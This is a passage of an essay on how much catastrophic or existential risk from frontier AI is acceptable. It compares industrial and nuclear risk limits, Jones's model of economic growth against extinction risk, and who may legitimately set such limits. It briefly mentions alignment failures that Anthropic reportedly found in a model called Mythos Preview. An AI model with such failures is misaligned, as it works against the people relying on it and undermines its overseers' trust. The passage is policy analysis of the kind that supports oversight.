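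European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, requiring each new one to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. That works when a new train replaces an old one, but a new AI model usually joins the models already in use, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have copied it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially, and calls it a "slippery slope" for a developer to compare each open-weight release with its own previous one. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the companies making such comparisons, acknowledges the same danger of "risk creep".

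A limit on the industry's total risk would prevent this. In the example, a regulator could divide the 0.9 points equally and count 0.3 against each developer, regardless of who released first. But someone would have to add up the risks across the industry, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often don't explain how to add up even the different risks of one model. Until someone works out the industry's total, developers can reasonably use marginal risk to judge whether withholding a particular model would help, but it is a poor measure of whether the industry is safe enough.

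### Which number?

The figures that a developer might borrow or adapt differ enormously:

| Source of the figure | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration by Campos and colleagues | An AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 10% a year |
| British limit for industrial sites | One accident kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US benchmark for reactors | Core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year |
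| Dutch nuclear limit | One accident kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year |
| Collider calculation, allowing 1,000 expected deaths | Everyone dies | 1.5 in 10 million in total |

Campos and colleagues chose 10% as an illustration and didn't derive it from costs and benefits. The nuclear figures have a longer history, but other industries don't agree on a standard either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

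Extending a nuclear limit to human extinction produces an absurd result. The Dutch rule limits the probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people to 10^-5/*N*² a year, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. For eight billion deaths, *N* is 800 million, and the limit is about 1.6 × 10^-23 a year. No evidence could show that an AI model, or almost anything else, meets it. The rule was chosen for reactor accidents and can't guide decisions about a risk this far outside its range.

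AI developers may be unable to meet even a limit that is extremely lax by industrial standards. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that Anthropic has a realistic path to keeping the total existential risk it imposes below 2% if it builds powerful AI within about five years. By "realistic" he means more than 10% likely to work, and by "risk" he means what a reasonable evaluator would estimate in advance. He still thinks Anthropic will probably avoid causing an existential catastrophe. He was objecting to a sentence in Anthropic's April risk report that seemed to promise a path to keeping risks low. Anthropic replied that the sentence referred only to the alignment failures it had already found in Mythos Preview, and changed the text.

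If an existential catastrophe killed everyone, a 2% risk of one would mean 160 million expected deaths. Spread over five years, that risk would expose each person to about 40 times the yearly risk of death that Britain's safety regulator considers tolerable for the public. If Greenblatt is right, a limit taken from any other industry would stop Anthropic from building the systems it plans. Supporters would see that as a reason to adopt a limit, while opponents would answer that reactors and chemical plants don't offer comparable benefits.

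### How much risk could growth justify?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs the economic benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction, and society chooses how long to continue. The gain and the risk balance when people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about six today, and it rises as people get richer because they have more to lose.

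How fast it rises depends on a parameter, γ, that measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before:

| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4.4% |
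| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2.4% |

Economists regard both 1 and 2 as plausible values of γ, but the acceptable risk falls from 1 in 3 when γ is 1 to less than 1 in 20 when γ is 2. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit. On Jones's assumptions, even infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, so no amount of growth could justify a one-time extinction risk above 1 in 7.

Jones found that the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money. Someone who cared only about the number of years they had left would accept a risk of up to 50% to double them. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on medical progress than on ordinary economic growth.

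The simplest model leaves out a developer's most important choice, whether to wait. It fixes the risk at 1% a year, so safety research can't reduce it. If waiting five years would halve the risk and the benefits would still arrive, a risk that looks acceptable in the table could be far too high. The delay would also do very little harm to future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. The model is a good argument against a one-in-a-billion limit that applies whatever the benefits, but it doesn't justify a company taking a 2% risk that it could have reduced by waiting.

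### Who can accept the risk for everyone?

Jones's model has a single decision-maker who adds up everyone's gains and losses, but real people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose AI would give everyone ten more years of life, and each person cares only about their own years. Someone with two years left would accept an extinction risk of up to 83%, while a child with 75 years left would refuse anything above 12%. A limit set at the average of the two would be higher than the child would consent to.

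Nobody can opt out of the risk of an AI catastrophe. An astronaut can refuse a flight and a patient can refuse a drug, but people who never use AI would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. Requiring everyone's agreement would be unworkable because one person could then block a technology that might save millions of lives, so some institution has to decide for people who disagree.

AI companies now decide how much risk is acceptable, but they have the weakest claim to do so because they earn the revenue and nobody elected them. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the limit through a democratic process. Until that happens, they want developers to state their own limits, consult the public and justify any departure from other industries' standards. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, also concedes that the acceptable balance of risk and benefit is a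 matter for "inclusive public discourse".

A regulator would need legitimacy, and it might also have to produce its own risk estimates, since companies would have an incentive to submit low ones, as Koessler and colleagues note. Producing estimates would take expertise and access to unreleased models. A legislature could start with the smaller step of requiring developers to publish their estimates and reasoning, so that the public could see what risk it was being asked to accept.

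National regulators have limited reach. An American agency could bind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not developers in China. Most of the people exposed to the risk also can't vote in American elections. An international agreement could give more of them a voice through their own governments. It would also weaken the argument that a careful developer has to continue because a careless one will.
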